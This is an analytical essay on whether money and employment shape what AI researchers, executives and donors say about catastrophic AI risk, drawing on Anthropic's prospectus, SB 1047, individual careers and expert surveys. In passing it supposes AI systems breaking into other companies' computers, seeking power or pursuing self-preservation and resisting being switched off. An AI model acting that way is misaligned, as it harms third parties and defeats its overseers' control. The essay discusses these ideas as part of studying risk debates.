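Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, even though Altman and Sundar Pichai had both called for regulation by then. If the big companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they should have supported the bill or asked for a version that covered everyone. Their opposition is strong evidence against the capture claim, at least for this bill. It fits much better with a different cynical explanation, that executives call for regulation in general because it makes them look responsible, and their companies then fight the particular laws that would bind them.

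Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, a far weaker California law that took effect in 2026. Before endorsing SB 53, however, Anthropic had asked for amendments to SB 1047. After legislators made many of them, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he wasn't certain.

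Lansing's comparison supports the suspicion that Anthropic prefers rules it can easily comply with, but not the idea that it wants rules its competitors can't afford. A company trying to keep competitors out would want the expensive law, since a weak one is a poor barrier to entry.

Amodei's call for a global slowdown raises the same question. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Anthropic would benefit from an agreement that held every company to the same rate of progress, because the leaders would keep their advantage, but it would lose ground under one that restrained only the most advanced models, because competitors could catch up. The details of any proposal would therefore be better evidence about motives than the general call. Refusing to slow down alone is weak evidence of greed,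 since someone who sincerely feared AI might also think it pointless to stop while others carried on.

### Present harms

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they write that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns". They reason that if AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. Companies can therefore look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding blame for what their products do now.

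This is a good argument about talk and research grants, which cost a large company little. It is much weaker for a slowdown or binding limits, which would reduce profits immediately even if no catastrophe ever came. It also leaves out the outcomes between business as usual and extinction. For example, a model that breaks into another company's computers is a small case of the loss of control described in the extinction warnings, and it can lead to lawsuits and lost customers this year.

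The distraction claim also needs evidence that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

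These experiments measured public opinion after people read a few headlines. Müller and Spielkamp are more concerned with where money and legislators' time go, both of which are limited. A foundation that spends an extra $10 million on alignment can't spend that money investigating discrimination by software. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on alignment while universities do more on bias. This fits Müller and Spielkamp's version of the claim, although companies may simply study what their engineers know how to fix.

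### Donors who already believe

Critics also say that many AI safety organisations depend on a few donors who were already convinced that AI could be catastrophic. The most important is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Müller and Spielkamp say that it has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also say that "outsized resources" go to longtermism and effective altruism, a related movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The $336 million figure comes from a 2023 estimate and is now out of date. The grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 alone equalled about 7% of it.

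Donors like these could make a field sound more alarmed without any researcher changing their mind or misstating their views. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think catastrophe is likely. A donor who shares their view funds 15 of them and only five of the other 80. Three quarters of the funded researchers are alarmed, compared with a fifth of researchers overall. If the funded researchers also have more time to write papers and meet politicians, the public will hear mostly from them.

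As an example of how such money reaches politics, Müller and Spielkamp cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access. If Heinrich's position had moved towards the funder's after Katz arrived, that would be evidence of influence, but Müller and Spielkamp don't say whether it did.

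In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, explained why it would make AI risk a priority. He argued that the stakes were extremely high and that few other funders were working on the problem. Anthropic didn't exist until five years later, so the donors' concern can't have started with their investment in it. Karnofsky gave a reasonable defence of the choice of cause, and most foundations fund people who share their aims. But his argument doesn't address the worry about dependence, because an organisation that gets most of its budget from one donor who believes the risk is serious would still stand to lose money if it concluded that the risk was small. The case that the field is neglected is also weaker now that governments and AI companies fund safety research.

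### What Anthropic told investors

In late September 2026, Reuters and other news organisations saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The company planned to warn investors of "existential risks to humanity". The public version followed on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also acknowledged that people inside it share this concern.

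The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, Mills reports, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length is a poor measure of alarm, though, because much of the section deals with computing contracts, customers and insurance. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, says companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

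American law requires companies to disclose such risks when they sell shares, and a company that leaves out a risk it knows about may face lawsuits. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. After that, Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the risk in the prospectus whether he meant it or not. The extinction warning in the prospectus is therefore almost no evidence about motive for either side.

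The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that Anthropic's prospectus also warned about effects on mental health and particular dangers to children. This is slightly more useful evidence because it suggests the company wasn't trying to distract investors from present harms, though the same legal duty applies to those warnings.

The prospectus plays down the danger, even though it was written to sell shares. If the warnings were a pitch to investors, we would expect them to be strongest there. Mowshowitz adds that the prospectus also plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. Boston 25 News suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are Anthropic's "main selling point", and the founders do present the company as a way to get the benefits while avoiding the dangers. That pitch is about being trustworthy, so Anthropic has a reason to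 emphasise danger from AI in general but to be reassuring about its own models.

The prospectus also bears on whether a company tones down its warnings when they threaten its business. Anthropic told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from powerful politicians and could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. It expects to continue its advocacy anyway, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This counts somewhat against the hype claim, but a stated intention is weaker evidence than continuing once the harm has occurred. The most serious harm to its business so far came from another dispute. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance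 or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up business for a principle in that case, though not one about extinction.

### When money can push both ways

One view is that company money makes people play down danger, and another is that it makes them exaggerate it. Both can't be right about the same tie and the same question. Suppose an engineer would put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if she had no shares in a lab. Her shares may give her reasons to go both higher and lower, but their overall effect can only be in one direction.

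Both views can be right about different ties or different questions, as these plausible examples show:

| Tie | Question | Answer that would suit the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a leading lab | Will AI soon be very powerful? | Yes |
| Shares in a leading lab | Should governments halt frontier training? | No |
| Shares in a small start-up | Should every developer need an expensive licence? | No |
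| Grant from a donor who fears catastrophe | Is catastrophe likely? | Yes |

A shareholder in a lab could therefore gain both from exaggerating what AI will be able to do and from resisting limits on building it. It is less clear whether the shareholder would gain from exaggerating the risk of catastrophe, because talk of danger can convince customers that AI is powerful but can also give politicians a reason to pass new laws. Executives mostly softened their warnings as their companies grew, and Anthropic was more cautious with investors than with the public. This suggests that shares in an established lab give people more reason to play down catastrophe than to exaggerate it. The incentives could be different at a new lab that needs attention, or at a non-profit whose main donor fears catastrophe.

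## The view that conviction comes first, tested on people whose ties changed

Critics who think money makes people complacent about AI and critics who think it makes them alarmist share an assumption, which is that the money comes first and the opinion follows. A third view reverses the order. People form their opinions early, then take the jobs, start the companies and accept the grants that fit them. The argument has three premises:

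1. Many founders and staff held their views before they had any money in AI.
2. People with the same employer and similar equity disagree with each other.
3. Some people say what they think at a cost to themselves.

Supporters conclude that a financial tie doesn't determine which side a person takes. All three premises are true, but they are consistent with more financial influence than supporters tend to admit.

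### Views that came before the money

Amodei and Altman were warning about superhuman AI before their companies existed, and some of their staff had also written about its risks before joining. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was lead author of a 2019 paper on how training could produce a model with goals its makers never intended. He joined the company about four years later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about AI systems that seek power. He moved to Anthropic in late 2025 and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

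An early conviction doesn't show how a person's views have changed since. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, writes that the founding slogans of technology companies tend to end up "hollowed out by the ordinary pressures of growth and competition". Anthropic may be an example. It now pushes the frontier of AI, though Carlsmith reports some evidence that its early investors thought it had committed not to. He thinks the original reluctance was genuine, because the company took costly steps to hold back, but that reluctance did not last. Someone could have kept the same fear of extinction through all of this and still come to accept conduct that would once have seemed reckless. So the first premise is strongest for views about how likely a catastrophe is, and much weaker for views about what a company should do about it.

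Another objection is that companies hire people who can accept their strategy. Those who can't either never apply or leave. One OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that selective hiring is "very real", that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress.

Departures alone can change the balance of opinion at a company a great deal. Suppose a lab starts with 100 researchers, half of whom think catastrophe is likely. Each year a fifth of the worried researchers and a twentieth of the others quit, and the lab hires nobody. After three years about 26 worried researchers and 43 unworried ones remain. The worried share has dropped from 50% to 37%, although nobody has changed their mind.

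Supporters of the third view can accept all of this, since they already claim that selection happens. But they should be more careful about treating agreement among staff as evidence that a company's strategy is sound. Anthropic seems to select for people who are afraid of AI and also think a careful company should build it before a careless one does. If most of its staff believe both things, that may only reflect who applied.

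### Disagreement inside one company

People at the same lab give very different answers. Carlsmith expected to be "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Yet Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff in general "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

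We would expect colleagues to disagree widely if employers shifted their opinions but didn't determine them. Suppose three colleagues would put the risk at 8%, 20% and 60% if they owned no shares, and that owning shares lowers each estimate by a quarter, to 6%, 15% and 45%. They still disagree widely, and an outsider who heard them argue couldn't tell that owning shares had lowered all three estimates.

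Colleagues also rarely have similar equity, because senior staff usually own more. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is the opposite of what we would expect if shares made people play down danger. But this is one person's impression, and there are other possible explanations. Many senior staff joined when Anthropic was small and had little to offer except its mission, and senior people also risk less by speaking frankly.

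Selection removes nearly all disagreement among staff about whether it's acceptable to work at the company. Hubinger, Carlsmith and Coxon all think the danger is grave, but only Coxon decided he had to leave. Everyone who still works there has either concluded that doing so is acceptable or not acted on the opposite conclusion. Employment therefore predicts a person's answer to this question almost perfectly, even if staff disagree about probabilities.

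### Speaking at a cost

Some people lose money by speaking out or leaving, as Coxon did. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity. But the loss is often smaller than it looks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Leaving can also bring an audience and a new job. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026, and later wrote publicly that humanity may not survive the race to build machines smarter than people.

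The people most likely to accept a loss for speaking out are those who would lose little. After four months at Anthropic, Coxon had far less to lose than a colleague with four years of unsold shares. If that colleague kept quiet, nobody outside the company would know their views.

Together, the three premises refute the crude claim that you can tell what people think just from who pays them, but they can't show whether money pushes opinions in one direction on average.

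### Comparing people with their earlier selves

People with ties differ from people without them in temperament, training, politics and much else. One way round this is to follow the same person through a change in ties. A simple model of somebody's stated view at a given time is:

view = fixed disposition + (effect of the tie × tie) + effect of the times + everything else

Here "tie" is 1 if the person has a company tie and 0 otherwise. The fixed disposition is the same at both dates, so subtracting the earlier view from the later one removes it and leaves the effect of the tie, plus the effect of anything else that changed.

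AI improved quickly between 2023 and 2026, and people whose ties stayed the same also became more worried. A fair test therefore has to compare people whose ties changed with similar people whose ties didn't. If a researcher who leaves a lab raises their estimate of the risk from 10% to 30% over a year, while a similar colleague who stays goes from 10% to 25%, then at most 5 of the 20 points look like an effect of leaving. Even this assumes that the researcher didn't leave because of the change of mind.

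### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it paid $44 million for the small company he had founded with two of his students. For most of his time there he thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. By early 2023 he had changed his mind, and in May he announced that he had left.

He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He told the New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit, and he had not signed that spring's open letters. After leaving, he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years.

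Hinton's belief therefore changed while Google was still paying him, and he spoke more freely after he left. By his own account, the tie had affected his public position, so his case is one of the better pieces of evidence that company ties influence what people say, though it offers no evidence that they influence belief. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of money. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work, and he may have kept Google shares after his salary ended. He also made a point of saying that Google had acted very responsibly, so he didn't leave in order to attack it.

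### Elon Musk

Musk moved in the opposite direction, from criticising the leading labs to owning one. In 2014, a year before he helped start OpenAI, he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he had donated to, organised the letter.

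Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. In July he presented it to the public as xAI and said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic. His support for the letter therefore does not clearly predate his commercial interest, because he was already preparing to compete with the companies he was asking to stop.

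Musk's stated view changed very little as his stake grew. In August 2024, three months after investors valued xAI at $24 billion, he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Musk quickly agreed, even though his company SpaceX had been increasing its spending on AI, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times.

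Musk started a lab but did not move towards Zuckerberg's position, which counts against the idea that owning a lab pushes people to oppose restraint. But opposing restraint may not have served his interests. In March 2023 he had no model to sell, and a six-month halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up with OpenAI. His support for SB 1047 is harder to explain this way, because the bill would probably have bound xAI too. The main change was that he went from asking others to stop building to building AI himself, while continuing to say much the same about the danger.

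### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith's case is the best documented of these, because he had published estimates before he moved and wrote at length about his reasons. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised that to more than 10% the following year. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future. He also wrote that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

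His new job came with a salary and, if he stayed long enough, equity, though he did not say how much. He already had financial ties to AI through his shares in listed companies whose value depends on it, and through his previous employer, whose main donors had been early investors in Anthropic.

In the post, Carlsmith promised to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his equity lose its value, but he admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader asked why someone helping to shape the company's model, Claude, should stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real but the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for freedom, security and his family. He would accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more. He also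 conceded that the conflict would begin before any shares vested, because he had to stay to get them.

An Anthropic employee said that his equity had hardly any effect on his judgement compared with his friends and workplace, and that he had never noticed it affecting a decision. Another reader replied, correctly, that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee's point doesn't help the company much, because if colleagues bias people more than shares do, a safety researcher who refuses equity removes only the smaller source of bias.

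Another critic called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suspected that Carlsmith had rationalised his way to the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith answers that kind of charge in the post by saying he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he isn't sure, and that he could do good there even if it doesn't. His position is coherent, but it is also the easiest one to hold for someone who wanted the job.

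His later writing is a better test. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written after he had joined Anthropic, he still argues for the ability to slow or stop development. He says the law should forbid a company whose product might kill everyone from proceeding until it has satisfied a neutral third party. He also disputes a common justification for racing, that each side does best by going ahead whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if a competitor does, and 10% if both hold back. If the competitor is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if the competitor holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be in your own interest.

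The essay has many caveats, including Carlsmith's worry that international limits could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. But he had raised the worry about concentrated power before he joined, when he also rejected the idea that safety researchers should work only on slowing AI down. His position on restraint doesn't seem to have changed.

This is only modest evidence against influence, because Carlsmith had already put his views in writing and a reversal would have been embarrassing. Before joining, he had also secured the freedom to publish without approval on anything except his work at the company. And his views on regulation carried little risk at a firm whose chief executive also asks for rules. The evidence would be stronger if he concluded that Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company did. He wrote before joining that such a time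 might come, and saying that it had come would put his job and his shares at risk.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Coxon had known the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe since school, where he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He still joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and images. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher". A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it was too dangerous, but failed. Coxon says he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

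Around May 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned on 8 September. The Irish Times quotes him as saying that his worry had built up gradually until "eventually it kind of snapped, and then I decided to leave". Like Hinton, he changed his mind before he left, so leaving can't have caused the change.

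He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because none of his equity there had vested. Nobody has reported what those shares would have been worth. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), an Agence France-Presse interview on the day Anthropic listed in November, says most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

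He then accused both companies of irresponsibility, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor. He feared that the race would force it to. At Stanford on 9 November he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but hesitated to part with them. After widespread mockery he pledged all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, which he had not yet named when he spoke to the agency. He also said that he expected to work for a non-profit, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

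The pledge reduces his personal stake in OpenAI's success, but a higher share price would still mean more money for causes he supports. A job at a non-profit could also tie him to donors who share his fears. If he sounds more alarmed in 2027, people who think money drives alarm could attribute that to the donors, even though he was alarmed before he had any tie to them.

Some enthusiasts for AI think Coxon's exit was part of a plot to get rules that favour the biggest companies. Non-profits with funders connected to effective altruism did spread his posts quickly, which helps explain why so many people heard him but not why he believed what he said. Coxon says he decided alone and asked for advice afterwards.

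Hubinger is the closest thing to a comparison case, because he worked at the same company and spoke in the same week but stayed. In reply to Coxon's post, he said that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation.

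Hubinger, who stayed at his company, said almost the same thing about the danger as the man who had left, so he evidently didn't have to leave to say it. He may not have risked much by giving his figure, because Amodei, the chief executive, had already given 10% to 25%. Admitting that the company had no plan was bolder, especially while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

They differed over what to do. Coxon said that neither lab was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to ask whether they should keep their heads down. Hubinger kept working at one of them. His salary and shares may make staying look more reasonable to him than it is, as the influence view holds, or he may have stayed because he already thought it reasonable, as the selection view holds. Both explanations fit everything the two men have said.

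Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Messages between staff partly support him. The Irish Times reports that one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Several researchers at other labs spoke up within days. Their ties had not changed, but speaking probably felt less risky that week.

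### Why famous cases mislead

People know about these five because each was striking. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the frontier labs since 2023. Many more people joined, left or moved between labs over the same period without any journalist asking for their views on extinction, so news coverage misses people who arrive worried and are slowly reassured.

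Suppose that 1,000 people leave AI companies. A hundred leave because they have grown more worried, and the other 900 leave with their views unchanged. Leaving changes nobody's mind, but if reporters write about only five of these people, all from the first hundred, anyone relying on those reports would conclude that people become alarmed when they leave AI companies.

Hinton and Coxon each changed his mind and then left his company, which fits the view that conviction comes first. Musk and Carlsmith instead joined companies, and neither became noticeably calmer about AI. That is evidence against money having a large effect on belief, but both men were famous for their views or had published them, which makes it unusually hard to back down.

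A better study would take everyone who joined or left a lab in a given year and compare what they said before and after. Coxon would have appeared in it twice. When he left OpenAI, he kept his shares, went to a competitor and attracted no public attention.

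## Whether employer and funding match opinion across the field

No study seems to have followed everyone who joins or leaves a lab. Surveys offer a cruder comparison between people with different employers at one point in time, and either selection or influence could explain any gap in opinion they find. Most surveys also record only where a person works, so a professor funded by a lab counts as an academic, and an engineer who has sold all her shares still counts as industry.

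### Large surveys that say little about employers

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the project's 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. People answered the latest survey in December 2024, 21 months before the results came out in September 2026.

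*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the project emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six venues in 2023, and that 2,052 of them, about 10%, replied. After the project removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. In the best-known question, the project asked how likely it is that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

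Neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts' notice breaks these answers down by employer. The survey also probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, the people whose ties are in dispute, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey round, which included a check on who had replied. Most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but researchers can only check traits they know about people who didn't answer, and those don't include opinions about catastrophe. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. That difference of up to 13 percentage points is larger than most of the gaps between employers that other surveys have found.

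Some newer studies can't settle the matter either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts and recorded what kind of organisation they worked for. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities, so one changed answer among the nine would move that group's result by 11 percentage points. The website Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers in early October 2026, just after several executives had called for a slowdown. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow, but Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, which reports the poll, doesn't break the results down by employer.

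### Where industry and academia differ

Three other surveys do compare the sectors. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose survey of 4,260 researchers was mentioned earlier, invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and had a response rate of 7.6%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

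| Survey | Question | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Companies should train models only on work whose creators gave explicit permission | 47% | 43% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Hype is what worries me most about AI | 4% | 7% |
| Field | Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | 3.27 | 3.57 |

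The gap in the Pew survey is by far the largest, and it is big enough to help predict individual answers. If the two groups were the same size, guessing without knowing which group someone was in would be right about 50% of the time. Guessing that academics lack confidence and industry experts don't would be right about 60% of the time. But some respondents work for the companies they were judging. They may be loyal, or they may have seen good work that academics haven't. The question also measures trust, not whether either group thinks catastrophe is likely.

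O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in other sectors to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. That fits the view that company money makes people complacent. But the sectors didn't differ significantly on whether most people fail to understand the risks, or on whether computer scientists are the best people to understand them. The small gap on training data wasn't statistically significant either.

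The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into 51 categories. People in firms named hype more often than academics did, which is not what you would expect if company staff talk up their products. They also named jobs more often (9% against 7%). Only about 3% of all respondents named existential risk, and the paper doesn't list it among the differences between sectors.

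These small gaps need some caution because a team testing all 51 categories at the usual 5% level would expect two or three to look significant by luck alone. The paper also prints the same p-value, 0.00002, for the gap on hype, a gap on environmental harm and an unrelated comparison about privacy. That looks like a copying error, so the strength of the evidence is uncertain.

### Familiarity with safety research

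Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree about catastrophe. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field grouped them into academics, people in industry and safety researchers.

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
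| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.)

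Industry and academia barely differ, and not in a consistent direction. People in industry were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but they also more strongly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time. Field's percentages for the career groups exactly fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. With groups this small, the 0.3 gap between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated has a margin of error of about ±0.7.

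The safety researchers clearly differ from academics on the same statement, with a gap of 1.7 and a margin of about 0.9. In this survey, a person's job predicts their opinion much better than their sector does. Selection could easily explain this, since few people would choose to spend their careers on a danger they consider imaginary. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship in Cambridge, ERA, which funded the survey. Researchers from another programme might have answered differently.

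Field argues that opinions fall into two clusters. In the first, people see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that it will lack goals of its own, that we can switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, people see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. The evidence is a network of correlations between answers, which shows that certain beliefs go together but not that experts divide into two camps. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

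People who knew the safety literature were more worried. One of the four safety ideas was "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew that idea, 29% thought future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

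Many respondents did not know these ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism about catastrophe comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The correlation is too weak to support much of that argument. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. A good part of even that may come from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried. The worry could also come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

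Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on whether learning about the risks makes people more concerned. Participants each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle to concern, a well-written introduction might have had a larger effect. But a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers.

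Beliefs about AGI also predict people's worries. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 10% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. That eight-point gap is much larger than the three-point gap between firms and universities. But it is not very surprising, because doubting that AGI is coming is close to believing that the talk about it is hype, whereas a person's employer is a separate fact about them.

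### Inside the frontier labs

"Industry" in these surveys includes a bank's data scientists as well as the people who train frontier models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought views from inside the frontier labs. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked at other companies and two worked at non-profits. The interviews covered AI that could take over AI research, and whether each generation of systems might then build a better one faster and faster, which is called an intelligence explosion.

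Most lab researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Still, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The few who had little concern were mostly academics.

The people with the strongest company ties expected more powerful AI than others did and took the danger at least as seriously. This fits poorly with the idea that a lab salary makes people dismiss the risk, and better with the criticism that labs profit from making AI sound powerful. Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Other participants attributed the pattern to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. One former lab researcher credited experience, saying that insiders had watched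 progress at close range and had seen the arguments against it fail.

The interviews also cast doubt on using academics as a baseline. Lab staff said they discussed these scenarios regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. One thought that people at universities, by contrast, avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. A doctoral student said that raising it could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If labs reward belief in an intelligence explosion and universities punish it, both pressures add to the gap between them, and researchers cannot tell from a survey how much each contributes.

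Former lab staff should help separate the effects of experience and pay, because they keep what they learned but lose the salary. The four interviewed had mixed views, which might mean that belief fades after people leave or that doubters are more likely to leave, but the sample is too small to tell. Field and colleagues also recruited 10 of the 25 interviewees through personal recommendations and professional contacts, and used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the transcripts into the categories shown in their charts.

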